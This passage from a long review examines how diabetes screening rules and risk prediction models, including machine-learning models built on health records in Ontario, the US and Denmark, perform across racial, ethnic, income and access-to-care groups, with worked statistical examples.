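| White women | 98.2% | 26.5% | 55.6% |

The differences in sensitivity and specificity were statistically significant among men (P = 0.04 and P = 0.02, respectively) but not among women. O'Brien and colleagues consider the differences among men small and unlikely to affect health equity. That is reasonable for sensitivity as a whole, but the differences look larger when measured by the cases the rule misses. It misses 10.4% of Black men with prediabetes or diabetes and 2.1% of Asian men with them, a fivefold difference. About three in ten Black men who do not qualify for testing have one of the two conditions, although the confidence interval is wide (19% to 43%).

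The rule covers every man aged 35 or older. It also covers Black men under 35 with a BMI of 25 or more, because race counts as the extra risk factor they need. The Black men it misses must therefore be under 35 with a BMI below 25. A lower BMI cut-off for young Black men would reach some of them, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test one. They did find that the results depended on the blood test used. When they defined cases by fasting glucose alone, the rule's sensitivity for Black men was similar to that for other men.

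The rule covers nearly all Asian men. Among men with normal blood glucose, 87% of Asian men qualify for a test, compared with 66% of White men. One reason is that an Asian man under 35 needs only a BMI of 23 to qualify. Sensitivity plus specificity, minus 100, is a crude measure of how much better a rule does than random selection, which would score 0. The rule scores 26 for White men, 15 for Hispanic men, 14 for Black men and 11 for Asian men. By this measure, it separates men with high blood glucose from men without it about twice as well for White men as for the others. The weaker performance probably leads to unnecessary blood tests, which matter less than missed cases would because they are cheap and carry little risk.

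The rule's sensitivity for diabetes and prediabetes combined also depends heavily on prediabetes, because only about 3–5% of eligible adults in each group had a fasting glucose in the diabetes range, whereas 27–49% had one in the prediabetes range. The rule could miss a large share of one group's undiagnosed diabetes with little drop in this combined sensitivity. O'Brien and colleagues did not report sensitivity for diabetes alone, so their results do not show whether the rule finds undiagnosed diabetes equally well across races. They also used a single blood sample and no two-hour glucose test, which may have understated how many Asian Americans have high blood glucose.

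### Qualifying for a test and getting one

A screening rule can find diabetes only if the people who qualify get a blood test. Among adults who qualified under the Association's rule, O'Brien and colleagues found that the share who had had a glucose test in the past three years ranged from 43.8% for Hispanic men to 61.1% for Black women. White men had a higher rate than Hispanic men, at 55.1%, but White women had the lowest rate among women, at 55.6%.

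The rule is slightly more sensitive for Hispanic men, covering 94.7% of those with prediabetes or diabetes, compared with 91.4% of White men with these conditions. But if men with these conditions get tested at the same rate as other eligible men, about 41% of the Hispanic men and 50% of the White men with them both qualify and have had a recent test.

Age may account for part of the gap. Eligible Hispanic men were 40.7 years old on average, and eligible White men were 51.9. More than a third of the Hispanic men were under 35, compared with one in seven White men, and doctors test younger men less often. O'Brien and colleagues did not adjust the testing rates for age. The rates also rely on what people remember, and some patients have their glucose measured in a routine blood panel without knowing it. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the confidence intervals for Hispanic men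 (37.6–50.1%) and White men (51.4–58.6%) do not overlap.

Access to care is the other obvious candidate. As the previous section showed, Hispanic men who qualify for screening are much less likely than White men to have insurance or a usual source of care. The Task Force writes its rule for patients seen in primary care, and its B grade removes the copay only for insured people, so neither helps an uninsured man who has not been to a clinic in years. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that putting the existing rule into practice in every group would matter more for equity than any of the differences in accuracy they measured. The testing rates support that for Hispanic men. For Black men, both the rule and its use fall short, because the rule is least sensitive in this group and their testing rate is the second lowest.

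## Risk scores tested in multi-ethnic cohorts

A cohort study follows the same people over time, so researchers can compare each person's predicted risk with whether that person later developed diabetes. Cronjé and colleagues could compare only group averages. Researchers can also use cohorts to measure how well a score ranks people within each group. Most cohort studies have found that diabetes scores rank White participants more accurately than participants of African descent, although one published in September 2026 found slightly the reverse. Nearly all the studies found that the predicted risks needed recalibration to be reliable, including for White participants.

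### Two US cohorts

Mann, Bertoni and colleagues (2010), in *Comparative Validity of 3 Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction Scoring Models*, tested the Framingham, ARIC and San Antonio prognostic models in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, a US heart study. The San Antonio model came from the San Antonio Heart Study, whose participants were 62% Hispanic and 38% White. The test included 5,329 people aged 45 to 84 who did not have diabetes in 2000–2002. About 43% were White, 25% Black, 21% Hispanic and 12% Chinese American. Over a median of 4.75 years, 446 of them (8.4%) developed diabetes, defined as reaching a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or starting diabetes medication.

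The figures for Black participants come from Mugeni, Aduwo and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Diabetes Prediction Equations in African Descent Populations*.

| Model | AUC, all participants | AUC, Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ARIC | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| San Antonio | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The Framingham model, which was developed in a cohort that was 99% White, ranked Black participants by risk about as well as the other two models did. The AUC for a whole cohort also counts pairs in which the case and the non-case come from different racial groups, so it is not an average of the groups' own AUCs. The gap between the two columns therefore does not measure racial difference.

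Predicted and observed risks differed significantly for all three models (P < 0.001), but not after recalibration (P > 0.10). These results are for the whole cohort, where overestimates in one group can offset underestimates in another. Some of the initial mismatch may also have been unrelated to ethnicity. The models predict risk over 7.5 to 9 years, so Mann and colleagues scaled the predictions down in proportion to the shorter follow-up, turning a nine-year risk of 18% into 9.5%. This scaling is accurate only if new cases appear at a steady rate.

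A racial gap was clearer in the CARDIA study, which recruited Black and White Americans aged 18 to 30 in the mid-1980s. *Racial Differences in the Performance of Existing Risk Prediction Models* (Lacy, Wellenius and colleagues, 2016) followed 2,456 participants for five years after the 2005–2006 examination, when none had diabetes. It kept ARIC's inputs but re-estimated the weights in CARDIA. The AUC was 0.841, and adding HbA1c raised it to 0.863 (P = 0.03). By race, the AUC was 0.902 for White participants and 0.816 for Black participants (P = 0.008). If a person who developed diabetes were paired with one who did not, the model would therefore misrank them about 10% of the time among White participants and 18% among Black participants.

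Adding HbA1c did little to close the gap. Mugeni and colleagues reported an AUC for Black participants of 0.80 without HbA1c and 0.82 with it. Lacy and colleagues found better discrimination for White participants in every model they examined.

ARIC's race input cannot close the gap either. The published formula adds 0.4433 to the log-odds of every Black person, which raises their predicted odds of diabetes by 56% but does not change how they rank against each other.

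### Twenty-nine models in Amsterdam

The widest comparison comes from HELIUS, a cohort of adults aged 18 to 70 randomly sampled from Amsterdam's population register. The study defines ethnicity by where participants and their parents were born, whereas US studies usually use self-reported categories. It then divides people with roots in Suriname, a former Dutch colony in South America, into African, South Asian and smaller groups based on how they describe themselves.

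Obura, van Valkengoed and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Risk Assessment Models for Prevalent or Undiagnosed Type 2 Diabetes*, searched the literature for diagnostic models that need no blood test. They found 29 models from 25 studies, including the Bang score, on which the PRT is based, and calculated each model's predictions for 21,519 participants. They used only the first examination, between 2011 and 2015, so they compared each person's predicted risk with their diabetes status at the time.

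| Group | Participants | Had diabetes | AUC, range across models | AUC, Bang score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4,547 | 3.9% | 0.77–0.92 | 0.86 |
| Moroccan | 3,894 | 12.4% | 0.69–0.87 | 0.84 |
| Turkish | 3,598 | 11.4% | 0.69–0.86 | 0.83 |
| South Asian Surinamese | 3,035 | 22.2% | 0.66–0.83 | 0.80 |
| African Surinamese | 4,119 | 14.4% | 0.70–0.82 | 0.78 |
| Ghanaian | 2,326 | 14.4% | 0.61–0.81 | 0.77 |

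The ranges come from the paper's summary. Its detailed results include a few higher values, such as 0.84 for a model from China tested on Ghanaian participants.

For 28 of the 29 models, AUC was lowest, or tied for lowest, among Ghanaian participants. The AUC gap between Dutch and Ghanaian participants averaged about 0.11. It made no clear difference whether researchers had developed a model in an Asian, White or mixed population, but none of the 25 studies took place in Africa.

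Two British models that use ethnicity as an input unexpectedly had lower AUCs in the whole sample than in most of its ethnic groups. One had an AUC of 0.73 overall but 0.75 to 0.79 in every group except the Ghanaian one, and the other showed the same pattern. This can happen when a model ranks people well within groups but misjudges the groups' risks relative to one another. A likely reason is that the models divide people only into White and other. Obura and colleagues had to count Turkish participants as White and put Moroccan, Ghanaian and Surinamese participants together, although their diabetes rates ranged from 12% to 22%.

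Calibration was poor for all the models except one, which fitted only the Dutch group. Most models overestimated risk in every group, especially among people with high predicted risks. Recalibration improved the fit, but the remaining differences were statistically significant.

In a sample this large, even small prediction errors can be statistically significant. Obura and colleagues used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts people into bands of predicted risk and compares the expected and observed number of cases in each band. If a model predicts a 10% risk for a band in which the true rate is 11%, a band of 200 people would have 20 expected cases and 22 observed cases, a difference that could easily be chance. In a band of 20,000, the numbers would be 2,000 and 2,200, a difference unlikely to be chance, even though the error is the same size and would rarely matter to a patient. The test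 therefore shows that the models were not exactly right, but it does not measure how wrong they were for each group.

### Why a score can rank one group less well

A lower AUC in one group does not always mean that the score is faulty. People in that group may have more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank. The predictors may be less closely related to diabetes in that group, or diabetes status may be recorded less accurately, so that some apparent cases are not real.

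A simplified model makes these causes easier to compare. Suppose that the log-odds of the predicted risks (the sum b₀ + b₁x₁ + … in the logistic formula) follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, and that diabetes is uncommon. Then

AUC ≈ Φ(k × s / √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The calibration slope, k, is how much the actual log-odds rise when the predicted log-odds rise by 1. It equals 1 when the predictors matter as much as the score assumes, and it is smaller when they matter less. The groups in this table are invented.

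| Group | s | k | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 1.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| People's risks are more alike | 1.0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Predictors are a third weaker | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| A quarter of recorded cases are false | 1.5 | below 1 | 0.77 |

The last row assumes that people wrongly recorded as having diabetes score no higher than other healthy people, so the score ranks them above non-cases only half the time. The error rate is realistic. If 30 people in 1,000 have diabetes and a blood test gives a false positive for 1% of the others, about 10 of the 40 apparent cases are false.

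The AUC is almost the same in the last three rows, but the remedies differ. In the second row, people's risks are more alike, so every prediction can be correct and new weights will not help. In the third, the predictors are weaker, and different weights or better inputs might help. In the fourth, the outcome is measured wrongly, so researchers need a second blood test before they can judge the score. A calibration slope for each group distinguishes the second row from the other two, and repeat testing helps distinguish the third from the fourth. Few studies in this section report either.

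Age is the most common reason that participants' risks are more alike in one cohort than in another. *Validation of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) in a Central‐European Population*, a study in Hungary, found that the score discriminated much less well there than in the cohort used to develop it, and attributed the drop mainly to population characteristics, especially the participants' ages.

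CARDIA gives the best evidence on the causes of a Black–White gap. Its participants were all between about 38 and 50 at the start of follow-up, so a difference in the spread of ages is unlikely to explain the gap. The definition of diabetes does not seem to explain it either, because Mugeni and colleagues report that ARIC's AUC for Black participants was 0.80 whether or not the definition included HbA1c. Unsuitable weights are not the whole explanation, since the AUC reached only 0.82 when the researchers fitted the model with HbA1c to the 999 Black participants alone. The inputs therefore seem to predict diabetes less well among Black adults. Triglycerides may be one reason. They can stay low in people of African descent even when the body responds poorly to insulin, so a normal result is less reassuring than its weight in a score implies.

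*Assessing the added predictive ability of a metabolic syndrome severity score*, a separate analysis of 13,136 people from ARIC and the Jackson Heart Study of Black adults in Mississippi, supports this explanation. The same increase in the Bang score multiplied the odds of future diabetes by 2.32 in White women (confidence interval 2.04–2.65) but by only 1.76 in Black women (1.57–1.97), and the intervals do not overlap. The difference between White men (2.06) and Black men (1.86) was smaller and could be due to chance. An odds ratio measures how steeply risk rises with the score, so a narrower range of scores among Black women would not by itself produce this result.

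HELIUS is less helpful because it reports a significance test and plots rather than a calibration slope for each group. Obura and colleagues suggest that the models lack informative inputs such as education, income and access to care, which vary between ethnic groups. They also suspect that some answers are less reliable in some groups. For example, participants whose religion prohibits alcohol may under-report drinking. Neither idea has direct support in their data. The study also counted HbA1c as diabetes only from 7%, rather than the usual 6.5%, and had no two-hour glucose test, so it probably counted some people with diabetes as healthy.

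### Ghanaians at home and in Europe

In *Validation of prevalent diabetes risk scores based on non-invasively measured predictors*, Osei-Yeboah, Kengne and colleagues (2023) tested whether risk scores work equally well for Ghanaians wherever they live, as they should if ethnicity alone determined performance. They applied six diagnostic models to 4,843 adults without diagnosed diabetes from RODAM, a study of Ghanaians, including 2,075 living in Ghana and 2,768 in the Netherlands, Germany or the United Kingdom. Based on an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, 3.4% of those in Ghana and 5.5% of those in Europe had undiagnosed diabetes.

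The models ranked people moderately well overall, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75, but the best model in either Ghana or Europe could be the worst in the other. The SUNSET score, developed in Amsterdam among Surinamese and Dutch adults, had an AUC of 0.78 in Ghana and 0.70 in Europe. The Rotterdam model, developed among Dutch people aged 55 to 75, had an AUC of 0.64 in Ghana and 0.72 in Europe.

The Rotterdam formula explains much of its weakness in Ghana. It uses age, sex, obesity and blood pressure medication, but age adds nothing below 55, so every younger adult gets one of only eight possible risks. Participants in Ghana were 46 on average, and their average BMI was 24.9, compared with 29.4 in Europe. Few were obese, so the model had little information to distinguish them.

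Osei-Yeboah and colleagues report calibration for five of the six models, all except the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score. All five fitted poorly and generally overestimated risk. According to the formulas Mugeni and colleagues list, the lowest risk that SUNSET can give a person of African Surinamese origin is 15%, more than three times the 4.6% of RODAM participants who had diabetes. SUNSET's developers counted people with diagnosed diabetes as cases, whereas RODAM excluded them, so much of this overestimate comes from a difference in what the two studies measured. Recalibration greatly reduced the error.

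The best threshold also depended on where people lived. For the Cambridge score, a British model, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was a predicted risk of 8% in Ghana and 26% in Europe. Using the European threshold in Ghana would miss many cases that the lower one would catch.

The models' performance in RODAM also depended on the blood test used to define diabetes. When Osei-Yeboah and colleagues used fasting glucose instead of HbA1c, all six models discriminated poorly. HbA1c can also be misleading in this population, because inherited blood conditions that are common in West Africa can lower it and hide cases. The study does not establish which test is more accurate.

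Earlier testing may also have influenced the results. In Europe, 46.4% of participants had had a diabetes test in the previous two years, compared with 5% in Ghana. Doctors tend to test people with obvious risk factors first, and the study excluded anyone with a diagnosis, so the undiagnosed cases left in Europe may have been harder to predict. Osei-Yeboah and colleagues consider this implausible because undiagnosed diabetes was more common in Europe. But the higher rate could reflect more diabetes overall, and it doesn't show whether the remaining cases were typical.

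### Tests that found little or no gap

RODAM researchers later re-examined some of the participants, which allowed a test of prognostic models. In *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models predicted prediabetes or diabetes in these participants, a cohort of Black South Africans in Soweto and a mostly White cohort in northern Sweden. The models were the Finnish score, a French model, two versions of Framingham and the African Diabetes Risk Model, which was developed in Tanzania, Senegal and Guinea.

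| | Ghanaian | Black South African | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,607 | 515 | 3,044 |
| Median follow-up | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | 9.9 years |
| Developed prediabetes or diabetes | 17.7% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Standard deviation of age | 11.4 years | 6.0 years | 5.1 years |
| AUC, range across models | 0.62–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Expected-to-observed ratio, range | 0.09–0.90 | 0.08–0.45 | 0.04–1.78 |

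The models ranked people by risk no better in the Swedish cohort than in the two African cohorts, even though the Swedes were the closest match to the populations in which four of the models were developed. AUCs rose with the spread of ages, which was widest among Ghanaians and narrowest among Swedes. Three cohorts are too few to prove the link, but the formula above predicts it. The African model did no better than the others in the African cohorts, and it underestimated risk more than any other model in all three cohorts.

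Most of the underestimation arose because the researchers were predicting both prediabetes and diabetes with models developed for diabetes alone, which is much rarer. When Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues counted only diabetes, every AUC rose above 0.7. The only overestimate, Sweden's ratio of 1.78, came from a Framingham version without HDL cholesterol, which was missing for more than 75% of participants. Among the 664 Swedes with an HDL result, the ratio was 0.74.

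The Finnish score's fixed waist categories suit the women in the Soweto study badly. Women start to get points at 80 centimetres, but the average waist among these women was 93 centimetres, and 60% of them were obese. Most would therefore get points for their waists, which does little to separate high-risk women from the rest. Other research suggests that a threshold of about 92 centimetres would work better for them. A score that used waist size as a continuous measure would avoid the problem.

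The largest test found only small differences. Kokkorakis, Folkertsma and colleagues (2023), in *Effective questionnaire-based prediction models for type 2 diabetes across several ethnicities*, trained a questionnaire model on White participants in UK Biobank, a British cohort of about half a million volunteers. Its AUC for diabetes over eight years was 0.873 in White participants and between 0.819 and 0.883 in five other ethnic groups. However, the study counted only diagnoses that participants reported or hospitals recorded, and it excluded anyone whose blood test suggested undiagnosed diabetes at the start, the people screening aims to find. The AUC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks were accurate, which matters here because 8.2% of South Asian participants developed diabetes, compared with 2.8% of White participants.

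In Singapore, Chin, Chia and colleagues (2012), in *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes*, tested the same three models as Mann and colleagues in three Asian populations. Calibration differed greatly between the models. Among 732 women, the test statistic for disagreement between predicted and observed risks was 7 for ARIC, 37 for San Antonio and 113 for Framingham, where a larger number means a worse fit. Recalibration reduced Framingham's statistic to 53, still a far worse fit than the original ARIC model, even though ARIC was developed using data from only White and Black participants.

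### Groups with almost no evidence

None of these studies reports results for American Indian, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander adults. A separate model for American Indians comes from the Strong Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in American Indian communities. The model estimates four-year diabetes risk from age, waist circumference, blood pressure, fasting glucose, HbA1c, triglycerides and a urine protein test. *Large Cohort Data Based Group or Community Disease Prevention Design Strategy* gives the formula.

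The Strong Heart model gives age a negative weight. If two people have the same waist and test results, the one who is ten years older has about 25% lower predicted odds of developing diabetes. In ARIC's published formula, ten more years raise the odds by about 19%, and the PRT also gives more points to older people. One plausible explanation is that diabetes is so common in these American Indian communities that people who reach 65 without it are unusually resistant to it. The Strong Heart and ARIC models use different inputs, so their weights are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the common scores work for American Indians. The Strong Heart model cannot replace a questionnaire, because it requires blood and urine samples.

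For Alaska Native and Pacific Islander adults, even this kind of evidence appears to be missing. Research on heart disease is further ahead. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, a study of 542,848 adults, found that race-unaware equations for heart disease risk worked well overall, but less evenly across individual Asian groups.

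## Income, migration and access to care in models built on health records

Cohort studies examine every participant in the same way, so a risk score has similar information about everyone. Models built on medical records or insurance claims have only what clinics, hospitals and laboratories recorded during care, which is very little for people who seldom seek it. In Ontario, where every resident has public health insurance, one model's average predictions were close to the recorded rates of new diabetes among immigrants and in poor neighbourhoods. In the United States, another model caught fewer cases among people who delayed care or struggled to pay for it. The two results are compatible because the Ontario study measured deprivation by neighbourhood and left out people who had lost contact with the health system.

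### From a patient's record to a prediction

To train such a model, developers choose a date for each person and look back over a fixed period, often two years. They turn whatever the record holds for that period into inputs, such as the number of doctor visits, past diagnoses and the latest laboratory results. The label usually depends on whether a diabetes diagnosis appears in a later period. Developers fit the model on some of the people and test it on others.

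XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts people with yes-or-no questions, such as whether their last HbA1c was above 6%, and corrects some of the error left by earlier trees. People with no HbA1c result go down whichever branch fitted such people best in the training data, so the absence of a test affects the prediction.

The table compares two invented men aged 52 who have the same health.

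| | Regular patient | Man who avoids doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, country of birth, neighbourhood | recorded | recorded |
| Doctor visits in two years | 7 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | diagnosed | present but unknown |
| HbA1c | 6.2% | never measured |
| Five years later | develops diabetes, and a routine test finds it | develops diabetes, and nobody tests him |
| Label | diabetes | no diabetes |

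The second man's record gives the model few signs of his risk. Training on his label also leads the model to predict a low risk of diabetes for people with blank records.

Thin records are more common among poorer people. *Bias in medical AI*, a review of how missing data affects clinical models, notes that patients of low socioeconomic status receive fewer diagnostic tests for some chronic diseases and more often use several institutions, whose record systems may not be connected. A person can therefore have a thin record at one hospital despite seeing doctors regularly elsewhere. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that people with less access to care tend to have more incomplete records. Insurance claims data omit uninsured people entirely.

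Data on use of care can also make a model look better than it is. *Machine Learning with Social Determinants of Health for Cross-Sectional Diabetes Classification* analysed two rounds of a large US health survey. Food insecurity and other social factors added little to the classification of people with diagnosed diabetes, while use of care and other illnesses added more. But heavy use of care is partly a result of the diagnosis, which leads people to see doctors more often. Use of care would help much less in finding someone who has diabetes but has not seen a doctor.

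### The Ontario model

Ravaut, Harish and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model Using Administrative Health Data*, used records from Ontario's public insurance system to predict type 2 diabetes five years ahead. They drew a random sample of three million people and kept 2.1 million after exclusions. Their XGBoost model used more than 300 inputs, covering two years of doctor visits, hospital stays, laboratory results and prescriptions, along with age, sex, immigration status, country of birth and census measures of the person's neighbourhood. It estimated the chance of a new diabetes diagnosis within a three-month window. The researchers meant it for planning prevention programmes across a population, not for decisions about individual patients.

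The test set had 236,506 people whose records were not used in training, and 1,967 of them developed diabetes in 2016. The model's AUC was 0.80. The recorded rates that the model had to match are the paper's counts of new cases divided by its counts of three-month windows.

| Group in the test data | New cases | Cases per 10,000 three-month windows |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 1,583 | 19.7 |
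| Immigrants | 384 | 31.3 |
| Least deprived quintile of neighbourhoods | 358 | 16.2 |
| Most deprived quintile | 407 | 23.7 |
| Quintile with the lowest ethnic concentration | 303 | 22.1 |
| Quintile with the highest ethnic concentration | 703 | 25.7 |

Ravaut and colleagues report that the model's average prediction was close to the recorded rate in all these groups and in the quintiles between them. The only mismatch they found was a slight overestimate of risk for the heaviest users of health care. A model that ignored migration could easily have underestimated risk for immigrants, whose recorded rate was about 60% higher than that of long-term residents.

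The comparison is less precise than the size of the study suggests. The researchers plotted recorded rates and predictions on separate axes of a chart and did not report an expected-to-observed ratio for any group in the main text. There were only 384 cases among immigrants, so chance alone could move the recorded rate by about 10% either way.

Good average calibration is also the easiest kind of accuracy for a model like this to achieve, because immigration status and the neighbourhood scores were among its inputs. In an ordinary logistic regression with an input for membership of a group, the fitted risks satisfy

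sum over the group of (outcome − predicted risk) = 0

where the outcome is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. If the sum were above zero, the model would be underestimating the group's risk, and a larger weight for the group would improve the fit. Fitting stops only when the sum reaches zero, so the average prediction equals the observed rate in the training data. XGBoost does not guarantee this, but with 12.9 million training records it should come close, and the test data came from the same population.

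Average calibration does not measure how well a model ranks people by risk within a group. The main text reports no AUC or sensitivity by group, so it does not show whether the model identifies the right people among immigrants or in poor neighbourhoods.

Overestimates and underestimates may also cancel out within a group. The model overestimated risk for the 5% of the test population with the highest predictions. Immigrants made up 13% of the test records but 39% of the top 1% of predictions and 27% of the next 5%. If the model overestimated their risk as much as it did for others, it must have underestimated risk for immigrants with lower scores; otherwise their average predicted risk would have been too high.

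#### Neighbourhoods in place of incomes

The deprivation and ethnic concentration scores describe census areas of about 400 to 700 residents, so a low-income person in a rich area counts as well off. The scores also date from 2004–2008, and people may have moved by 2016.

Area averages can hide much of the difference in risk between income groups. Suppose that 3% of people with low incomes and 2% of everyone else develop diabetes. People with low incomes make up 40% of residents in poor areas, 10% in rich areas and 25% of the whole population. A model that ignores income would predict a 2.25% risk for everyone.

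| | True risk | Expected-to-observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Poor areas | 2.4% | 0.94 |
| Rich areas | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| People with low incomes | 3.0% | 0.75 |
| Everyone else | 2.0% | 1.13 |

By area, the model looks nearly accurate. For people with low incomes, it underestimates risk by a quarter.

Immigrants made up almost 30% of Ontario's residents in 2016, more than twice their share of the test records. This is partly because the researchers removed 103,613 immigrants who arrived after their two years of history would have ended, so the remaining immigrants had been in Canada for about five years or more. The results therefore do not apply to recent arrivals, who may still be finding a doctor.

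#### The people left out

The most important group that Ravaut and colleagues excluded was the 191,999 people whose last recorded contact with the health system came before the period for which the model was to predict diabetes. They were about one in 13 of the 2.55 million people left after those who had died were removed. More people were excluded for this reason than for already having a diabetes diagnosis (120,539).

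There are good reasons to exclude these people, since some had probably left the province and the records cannot show whether the others developed diabetes. But the group also includes residents who stopped seeing doctors, the people a screening programme most needs to reach. The paper does not break the group down by income or migration, so the effect of the exclusion on the comparison between neighbourhoods is unknown.

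The exclusion also relies on information a working system would not have. The model predicts from records that end about five years before the target period, but the researchers decided whom to remove by looking at later contact. A planner using the model today would have to score everyone, including people who will not see a doctor in the next five years.

People who stayed in contact could still be missed, because someone counts as a case only after a test and a diagnosis. *Predicting adverse outcomes due to diabetes complications with machine learning* (Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2021), a companion study by the same group, describes the rule used to identify cases from billing claims for Ontario's diabetes registry. Compared with diagnoses in medical charts, the rule finds 86% of people with diabetes and correctly leaves out 97% of people without it. If 100 of every 1,000 adults had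 a diagnosis, the rule would find 86 of them and wrongly include 27 of the other 900, so about a quarter of the people on the registry would not have diabetes. The researchers, however, infer that the registry contains almost no healthy people.

The companion study's model predicted hospital or outpatient treatment for complications among people with diabetes. For every complication, immigrants were underrepresented among the 1% with the highest predicted risk. The researchers cite earlier evidence that immigrants have fewer complications, but lower use of hospitals would produce the same pattern, because the data counted a complication only when it was treated there.

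Ontario is one of the easier places for a records-based model to work equally well across groups. Under its universal insurance, cost keeps fewer people from seeing a doctor, and one insurer holds the claims for all residents. Harish, Ravaut and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Machine Learning Algorithms on Routinely Collected Administrative Health Data*, report that the group's four Ontario models, including those for diabetes and its complications, were also well calibrated for rural and materially deprived residents, but give no figures by group. As of November 2025, researchers and community members in Peel Region, west of Toronto, were still designing a dashboard for the diabetes tools, according to the Population Health Analytics Lab's *CIFAR's AI for Diabetes Prediction and Prevention (AI4DPP) Solution Network*.

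### People who delay care or cannot afford it

Zink, Luan and Chen (2026), in *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*, measured each person's access to care using All of Us, a US research programme that combines volunteers' medical records with surveys. The preprint covers 134,513 participants who had linked records and had answered questions about health care. The researchers classed people as cost-constrained if they reported trouble affording care, and as having delayed care if they had put it off for reasons the survey listed. About 43% were cost-constrained and 35% had delayed care, with many in both groups. The researchers call the 46% in neither group the standard care group.

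Cost limited access to care for 56% of Hispanic participants, 50% of Black participants and 40% of White participants. A model that works less well for people with poor access will therefore tend to work less well for Black and Hispanic patients, even if race has no direct effect on its accuracy.

The researchers compared health records with the conditions participants reported, and counted a diagnosis as missing if a reported condition was not in the record. For 78% of the conditions examined, records were less reliable for people with cost-constrained or delayed care. These people also reported more illness. After adjustment for age, 12.5% of cost-constrained participants and 11.4% of those who delayed care reported type 2 diabetes, compared with 7.7% of those with standard care.

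Self-reports are an imperfect check on health records. Some people may have misread the survey's questions, which took the form "Including yourself, who in your family has had anemia?" More importantly, people can report only conditions that a doctor has told them about. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes has no diagnosis in either source, so the record is counted as accurate. If undiagnosed disease is more common among people with poor access to care, the true difference in record quality is larger than the study found.

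The researchers then trained models to predict new type 2 diabetes within two years in about 52,000 participants. Sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points lower for people with cost-constrained or delayed care than for people with standard care, and balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 3.6 points lower. If both figures compare the same two groups, specificity must have been about 2 points higher for people with less access, since (−9.4 + 2.2) ÷ 2 = −3.6. One would expect this pattern if the model tended to give these people lower risks and so flagged fewer of them.

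Incomplete records could produce that pattern, but so could age. In the diabetes sample, the average age was 45 for people who delayed care, 50 for cost-constrained people and 58 for people with standard care. A model that relies on age would give the younger groups lower risks even if their records were complete. Only 0.6–0.7% of participants, roughly 300 to 350 people, developed diabetes. Even if the test used all of these cases, the margin of error for a difference in sensitivity between two groups would be about ten percentage points. The gap is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

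Adding self-reported conditions to the inputs raised sensitivity for people with less access by 11.2 points and reduced the gap, which supports the idea that missing information matters. A clinic could collect the same information with a short questionnaire, but this would not correct labels that are wrong because nobody ordered a test.

All the participants were volunteers with medical records, and 76% of the diabetes sample was White. The study therefore compares people who get care easily with people who struggle to get it, and leaves out those who get none.

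### Test intervals in Denmark

One of the few comparisons by individual income and education concerns people who already have diabetes. Pedersen, Damslund and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising test intervals for individuals with type 2 diabetes*, used Danish register data on 57,872 people and 405,616 HbA1c tests from 2015 to 2018 to predict how long a patient could safely wait before the next test. The right interval was 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, depending on how soon the patient's HbA1c next exceeded about 6.5%. An XGBoost model predicted the right interval for 64.3% of tests, too long an interval for 22.9% and too short an interval for 12.8%.

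The researchers divided each group's false negative rate by that of a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates, and they counted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. Every education and income group fell within that range for the 9- and 12-month intervals, the two that exceed current Danish guidelines. Within that range, people with a medium level of education had a higher false negative rate at 12 months than people with higher education, and the lowest and highest income groups both had lower rates than the middle group.

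The band is lenient. If the model misses 40 of every 100 cases in the reference group, it can miss 32 to 50 per 100 in another group and still pass. Two groups at opposite ends of the band would both pass, although one would have a miss rate 56% higher than the other. Pedersen and colleagues describe the band as a threshold for statistically significant disparity, but a fixed range doesn't account for sample size, so a small group can fall outside it by chance and a large group can stay inside it despite a real difference.

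The band is almost meaningless when the error rate is high. The paper's error rate is the number of missed cases divided by all true cases. By the study's counts, nine months was the right interval for 4,568 tests, and the model chose a different one for 3,564 of them, or 78%. A group for which the model was wrong 97% of the time would have a ratio of 1.24 and pass, and even a group for which it was always wrong would have a ratio of only 1.28.

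The formula also fits poorly with the harm it is meant to detect. The paper describes false negatives as patients who are assigned too long an interval. But 12 months is the longest option, so a patient who should have been assigned 12 months and wasn't must have been given a shorter interval, which leads only to an unnecessary blood test. The dangerous error is assigning a long interval to someone who needs a test soon. Three months was right for 56,859 tests, and the model chose a longer interval for 31% of them. The comparison of income and education groups focused on the longer intervals, so it offers little reassurance about this error.

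Like the Ontario researchers, Pedersen and colleagues excluded people who had little contact with doctors. They kept only patients under 70 who had at least one HbA1c test a year, partly to reduce bias in the data. This makes sense for a tool that would be used only with regular patients. Denmark's free health care also reduces financial barriers. But education and income probably matter most for whether people get tested at all, and the study could not detect differences at that stage.

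### Other tests by income, insurance and place

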